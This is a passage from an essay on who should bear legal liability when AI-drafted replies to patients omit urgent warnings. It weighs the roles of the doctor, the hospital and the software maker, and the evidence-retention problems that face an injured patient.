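The case for shifting costs to makers is strongest when a small change to the software would prevent many errors. Suppose a tool drafts a million replies a year and omits an urgent warning from 100 of them. If doctors miss two-thirds of those omissions, 67 reach patients. A simple rule that withheld drafts on certain topics, such as a swollen leg after surgery, might halve the omissions, so that about 33 reached patients. To get the same result from review alone, doctors would have to catch two-thirds of the omissions instead of one-third. Even if one extra minute per reply were enough, it would add nearly 17,000 hours of work a year.

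The hospital sets the schedule, so it is better placed than the doctor to prevent errors caused by rushing. Making it liable for those errors would also give it a financial reason to reserve review time, which competition discourages. The doctor should still answer for ignoring an obvious danger when there was time to notice it, because shifting liability to organisations could otherwise make doctors less careful.

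Dividing liability this way fits the evidence better than putting all of it on one party but, as Giorgetti and colleagues acknowledge, measuring each party's share is a problem. Courts can reduce the risk to the patient by letting her collect the full amount from any liable party. If a court awarded Anna $1 million and blamed the doctor for 30%, the hospital for 40% and the maker for 30%, she could recover all of it from the hospital, which would have to pursue the other two for their shares. Some US states limit this, so she might have to collect each share separately.

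Dividing responsibility fairly also depends on evidence that may not last. Anna would need the original draft and records of the software version, how long her doctor spent on the draft, and how many messages were waiting. The hospital network in the Abridge study keeps its scribe recordings for only 30 days, and the EU AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months. Patients often have two or three years to sue. By the time Anna found a lawyer, the only evidence left might be the signed reply, with only her doctor's name on it.
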